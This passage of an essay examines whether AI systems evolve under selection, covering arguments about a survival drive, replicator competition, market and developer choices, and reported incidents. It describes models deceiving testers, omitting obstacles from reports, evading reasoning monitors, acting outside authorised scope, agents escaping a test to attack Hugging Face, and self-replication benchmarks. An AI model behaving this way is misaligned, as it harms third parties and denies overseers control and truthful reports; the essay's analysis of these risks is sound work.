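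These are mostly rules about what a system may do, and the letter does not give a level at which evolution becomes dangerous. Epidemiologists use a measure that might help, the average number of new infections each case causes. If each copy of an AI system leaves 0.9 surviving copies on average, the lineage will die out. If it leaves 1.1, the lineage will probably grow until it runs short of computers or people intervene. Regulators could set a limit well below 1, but the number would depend on both the AI system and how well other people's computers were defended.

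### Whether AI systems would have a drive to survive

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that AI systems would have no reason to want to dominate us. As Boudry and Friederich describe the argument, humans have such drives because natural selection shaped us, and it would not shape AI. Animals that did not try to stay alive left fewer offspring, but a language model does not have to find food or escape predators while it learns to predict text.

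Eric Drexler, whom Boudry quotes, argues that selection in AI development acts on parameters, designs and training methods, not on whole systems that must survive. A product may also combine dozens of models that each start up for one task and then stop, which would leave no lasting individual for a survival drive to protect.

Boudry adds that the word "goal" misleads us. An animal's drives apply in almost every situation and serve its own survival. A chess program's goal is to win a game, and the program has no preference about whether anyone runs it again. He thinks a drive for self-preservation would have to come from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

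One reply is that self-preservation helps with almost any goal. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would therefore have a strong drive towards it unless their designers prevented this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off. Researchers call such aims instrumental, because they serve some other goal. If this argument is right, a system that had never faced natural selection might still resist being switched off. Boudry finds the argument weak and speculative. It depends on the system planning ahead and knowing that people might switch it off. A chess program doesn't know this, but an agent that works for days on a difficult task might.

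Reinforcement learning may reward such an agent for finishing a long task. If interruptions stop it from finishing, training can favour actions that avoid them. Selection still acts on parameters, as Drexler says, but the whole system produces the behaviour that earns the reward.

AI systems may also learn self-preserving behaviour from people. Language models learn from text by people who wanted to stay alive and who wrote many stories about machines that rebel. Boudry uses this to explain why models have sometimes lied or attempted blackmail in tests. Séb Krier, who works at Google, similarly argues that a model in a story about a rogue AI will produce what a rogue AI would say, just as it will declare its love in a romance. Boudry considers the behaviour in these tests only the appearance of deception, because the model's future does not depend on whether it succeeds.

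He concedes that the appearance alone can be worrying. If a model can use tools, imitated blackmail can harm the victim as much as real blackmail. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 did not need malice to do it, as one reader of his essay pointed out.

Behaviour learned from text also weakens the claim that selection would need thousands of generations. Evolution may need that long to build a drive from nothing, but it can act quickly when the variation already exists, as in the guppy and fruit fly experiments. If AI models already differ in how readily they imitate a person trying to stay alive, selection could make this behaviour more or less common within a few versions. At present companies mostly try to make it less common. Boudry expects this to continue because AI laboratories retrain models that behave deceptively, but retraining works only for behaviour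 that they detect.

### Whether free competition would favour intelligence

If AI systems did escape human control, they might not become more intelligent. Someone claimed on the forum LessWrong in 2026 that selection rewards goals that lead a system to seek more intelligence. This could happen because a cleverer system should be better at finding computers, earning money and avoiding deletion. But a system that uses its resources to become cleverer has fewer left for making copies, and in Tierra the programs that copied themselves fastest were often the shortest.

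Suppose a small program and an AI agent both spread by breaking into computers. The program tries 1,000 computers an hour and gets into one in 1,000, so each copy makes one more every hour. The agent tries only one computer an hour, because it studies each target and has a very large file to transfer, but it gets into one in ten. Each of the agent's attempts is 100 times as likely to succeed. Yet if each starts with a single copy, after 24 hours there are about 10 copies of the agent and about 17 million of the program.

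The agent has other disadvantages. Fewer machines are powerful enough to run a large model, and its heavy use of processors may alert their owners.

The result could change if people fought back. The small program may depend on a single security flaw and can no longer spread once people have repaired it everywhere, while the agent can look for another flaw. As in the models of animal learning, intelligence could be worthwhile when conditions change neither too fast nor too slowly, and human defenders might cause change at that rate.

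Even then, simple programs might not disappear. If an agent found a new flaw, small programs that couldn't have discovered it themselves could copy the agent's method, much as Tierra's parasites used the copying routines of their hosts. Free competition could therefore support a few capable systems and many simple ones. Whether the most intelligent systems became more intelligent over time would depend on how much of the benefit of their discoveries they could keep.

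Simple replicators can also be dangerous. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. *Robot Evolution* argues that evolving robots with only an animal's intelligence could do serious harm because they have bodies, and that many of them might cooperate, as ants do. Müller and colleagues therefore think the point at which AI can evolve greater complexity by itself may matter more than the point at which it matches human intelligence.

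Boudry expects the damage from such replicators to be limited, because parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and arms races rarely end in permanent victory for one side. This is reasonable if feral AI behaves like a parasite, which needs a living host. It is less convincing if AI systems compete with us for electricity and other resources, since competitors have driven many species extinct. Boudry accepts that humans did this to several large mammals, but expects feral AI to face obedient AI systems that are at least as capable. For now, AI systems also depend on people to run power stations and make new chips, so any that destroyed human society would soon stop working.

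## What has been selected for in deployed AI systems

The only record of selection among AI systems comes from systems that people built and sold, because nobody has watched AI systems compete freely over many generations. Training pushes a model towards whatever earns reward. Developers then choose which models to release and build on, customers choose which to use, and regulators can restrict both choices.

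A model can succeed by running in many copies, earning a lot of money or serving as the starting point for later models. If selection favoured intelligence above all, the most capable models should do best on all three measures.

### The rising frontier

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models held the lead in turn, for a median of about seven weeks. The top score in June was about 161. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, lists a score of 167.

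The highest score so far can only go up, even if developers release good and bad models in random order. But new records would then soon become rare. In a random sequence of n results, the expected number of records is:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

If the 168 models in the index had been released in random order, about 5.7 of them would be expected to have taken the lead on release. Epoch AI counted 18 that did, including GPT-4, so new models have become more capable.

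Some changes of lead were too small to mean much. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. In Epoch AI's own table, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points, and the uncertainty range for each score is more than ten points wide. Epoch AI treats any increase as a new lead, and says that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

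McShea's minimum test for fossils checks whether the lowest values rise as well as the highest, and it also works for deployed AI systems. OpenAI sells models in several sizes, and Epoch AI's scores show how each size changed between two generations.

| Size | GPT-5 generation (August to October 2025) | GPT-5.4 generation (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 140.9 | 146.5 |
| Mini | 145.8 | 149.0 |
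| Standard | 150.0 | 156.2 |
| Pro | 150.5 | 157.9 |

The weakest model improved about as much as the standard one, which suggests a driven trend. Each of the four models has one successor, so differences in survival contributed nothing to the trend, and the selection term in the Price equation is zero. The whole average rise of 5.6 points comes from the other term, the changes OpenAI made between each model and its successor. Better designs and much larger training runs can produce such a rise without any model outcompeting another.

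Selection also happens inside companies, where researchers try many designs and drop most of them. Intelligence may have been selected for most strongly there, but outsiders rarely see the discarded versions, so they cannot measure how strong that selection was.

### What customers choose

Some of the few public data on demand come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found enormous variation in use, including some models that nobody used. Developers can name one model as a fallback for another, so a second-best model may still get some use.

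Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng (2025) estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, processed about 48 per cent of the tokens (small pieces of text) on OpenRouter. These models are usually weaker than the best closed ones. For example, DeepSeek's V3.2 scores 146.6 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 153.8 for GPT-5.2, which came out in the same month.

Measured in money, the result is very different. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the open-weight models earned only about 15 per cent of what customers spent. A token from a closed model therefore earned about five times as much on average:

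(85 ÷ 52) ÷ (15 ÷ 48) = 5.2

Cheap open models were nearly as fit as closed ones if fitness means the amount of work a model does, but far less fit if it means income, which helps to pay for successors. OpenRouter's data exclude people who download an open model and run it on their own computers, so open models' share of all use could be higher.

*State of AI* (2026) found almost no relationship between price and use on OpenRouter. A 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. At that rate, a model at a tenth of the price would have about 15 per cent more use. This suggests that many customers will pay a lot more for a model they consider better. It does not show that they ignore price, because cheaper models are often weaker.

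Customers also care about things that intelligence tests don't measure. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that companies hosting the same open-weight model differed in speed, reliability and the length of text they accepted. It also found that demand was concentrated on a few model families and persisted from one version to the next. A new version can therefore keep its predecessor's customers, which gives established families an advantage that need not reflect greater ability.

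Developers have responded to the demand for cheaper models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* claims that the model, released in autumn 2026, nearly matches GPT-6 Astra in several kinds of work at a fifth of the price per token. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, it came within 2.1 percentage points of Astra on one test of computer use, at about a seventh of the cost per task.

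Suppose Sol costs $1 a task and Astra costs $7. Over 1,000 tasks, Astra costs $6,000 more and completes 21 more, so each extra success costs about $286. That is worth paying when designing a bridge, but probably not when filling in a form. A customer who can tell when Sol has failed could try Sol first and use Astra only for the tasks Sol fails, and both models would stay on the market.

The gap was still small a generation later. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, scored within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a coding test at about a fifth of the cost. Many OpenAI employees try Sol first. OpenAI chose which results to publish, so independent tests might find a larger gap.

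However, a new cheap model often has to match an earlier flagship. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol beat GPT-6 Astra on everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost. Demand for cheap models may therefore slow the spread of the most capable ones without stopping the models most people use from becoming more capable.

Investment makes all these market data harder to interpret. A company can sell a model at a loss for years if investors expect later versions to earn more, whereas an animal that uses more energy than it takes in soon dies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November. A model's survival may thus reflect investors' beliefs about the future and be weak evidence of its usefulness today.

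### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, and the new reward weakened an existing one that had limited flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so the company released it.

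Training, the users in the trial and OpenAI's release decision had all favoured flattery, which made the model less useful as an adviser. This supports Cowen's assumption that people will spread AI systems that please them, but also shows why that assumption is only partly reassuring. The flattery did not last because it was obvious enough that people complained within days, but a milder form might have survived.

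Customers can also keep a weaker model in use, as they did with GPT-4o. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested that they missed the older model's personality, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Epoch AI scores the November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 129, which is 21 points below GPT-5. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, about six months after restoring it.

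### Models that developers held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model was a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But in internal tests it tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI told Bloomberg that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

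This is the clearest case so far of a developer rejecting a more capable model because it was less obedient. The rejected version's abilities may not have been lost, though, because a company can reuse a shelved model's data and training methods in later models.

GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released, became both more capable and better behaved. Digital Trends reports OpenAI's results from two safety tests.

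| Model | Failures in a computer-use safety test | Attempts to get round a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.4% | 64.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 17.4% |

A change in temperament this large would take an animal breeder many generations, but OpenAI made it in one version. A trait can also get worse just as quickly, as it did in GPT-6.1 Astra. Greater ability went with better behaviour in one of these models and worse behaviour in the other, so neither pattern always holds.

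OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI put tighter limits on the model's help with cybersecurity, which made it less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted work in that field. OpenAI thus gave up some usefulness for safety. But when reporting on its work, the new model was more likely to leave out obstacles it had met, and OpenAI was still investigating why. In early tests it was also worse at resisting attempts to bypass its rules, so OpenAI adjusted its limits on risky requests.

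The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), also quotes OpenAI's safety report as finding that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. On most of OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes equal scores as a sign that behaviour has got worse.

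These changes matter because developers can select only on what they observe. In the earlier example of the two assistants, customers chose the one that concealed its failures. GPT-6.2 Astra's incomplete reports are a real example of such behaviour, although OpenAI found and disclosed it. The published findings do not show that selection caused it.

OpenAI also paused training twice in 2026. In August it said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that its largest planned run remained on hold afterwards. The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this pause ended on 1 October.

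These decisions fit Boudry's domestication argument in Quillette, because people stopped the process, changed the conditions and started it again. OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

But the pauses were too short to slow progress much. The top OpenAI score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 11 points in the 259 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. At that rate, stopping all work for 25 days would mean missing a gain of about one point, and OpenAI did not stop all its work. Competition also discourages longer pauses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that there was "an incredible feeling of urgency to advance", partly to prepare for similar progress elsewhere. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months after OpenAI shelved its predecessor, and days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

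A developer does not control all copying of its models. In distillation, someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers, which gives the new model some of the same abilities. OpenAI strengthened its protection against unauthorised distillation in GPT-6.2. People still control this kind of reproduction, but they may be competitors who ignore the original developer's safety rules.

### What regulators have restricted

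Regulators have so far mostly selected on traits other than intelligence. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority raised privacy concerns about ChatGPT, and OpenAI suspended the service there for about four weeks. The authority ordered DeepSeek's chatbot blocked in January 2025. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values".

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating capability. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations could pose large-scale risks, and gives its developer extra duties. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 50 times that many operations, so the rule has not stopped companies from training much larger models. It may still affect how companies test and document those models.

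### Agents that broke out of their limits

The strongest evidence against treating today's AI as fully domesticated is an incident in July 2026. OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

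If METR is right, the agents pursued a good result in a way nobody wanted, as the Polyworld agents did when they spun in place. Training that rewards success may favour such behaviour unless it also penalises breaking the rules. METR's explanation of the agents' aims does not establish which part of their training produced the behaviour.

The agents escaped from a test, but people still decided which models would have successors. OpenAI used the incident to build an evaluation that measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers, did so in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. That is strong selection against the behaviour, but GPT-6.1 Astra then had trouble staying within its authorised scope, so the improvement did not carry over reliably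 to the next version.

Other weaknesses took longer to find. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The safety groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

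During the September pause, OpenAI also had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, but this doesn't rule out more difficult escapes.

An escaped agent would start an evolving population only if it could keep making copies that survived. The UK's AI Security Institute tested these abilities in *RepliBench* (2025), which has 20 groups of tasks on obtaining resources, copying a model, running it elsewhere and keeping it running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the groups, but in only nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks. The institute concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving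 rapidly. It later reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

Success on separate tasks exaggerates the chance of completing the whole process. If an agent had to pass four stages and had a 60 per cent chance at each, it would succeed in about 13 per cent of attempts:

0.6^4 = 0.13

If somebody shut down each copy after three attempts, each would leave about 0.4 successors on average, and the lineage would die out. With eight attempts, each would leave slightly more than one, and the lineage could grow. Real defences would probably make each stage harder than in the institute's simplified tests, but newer models are much more capable than those the institute tested in 2025.
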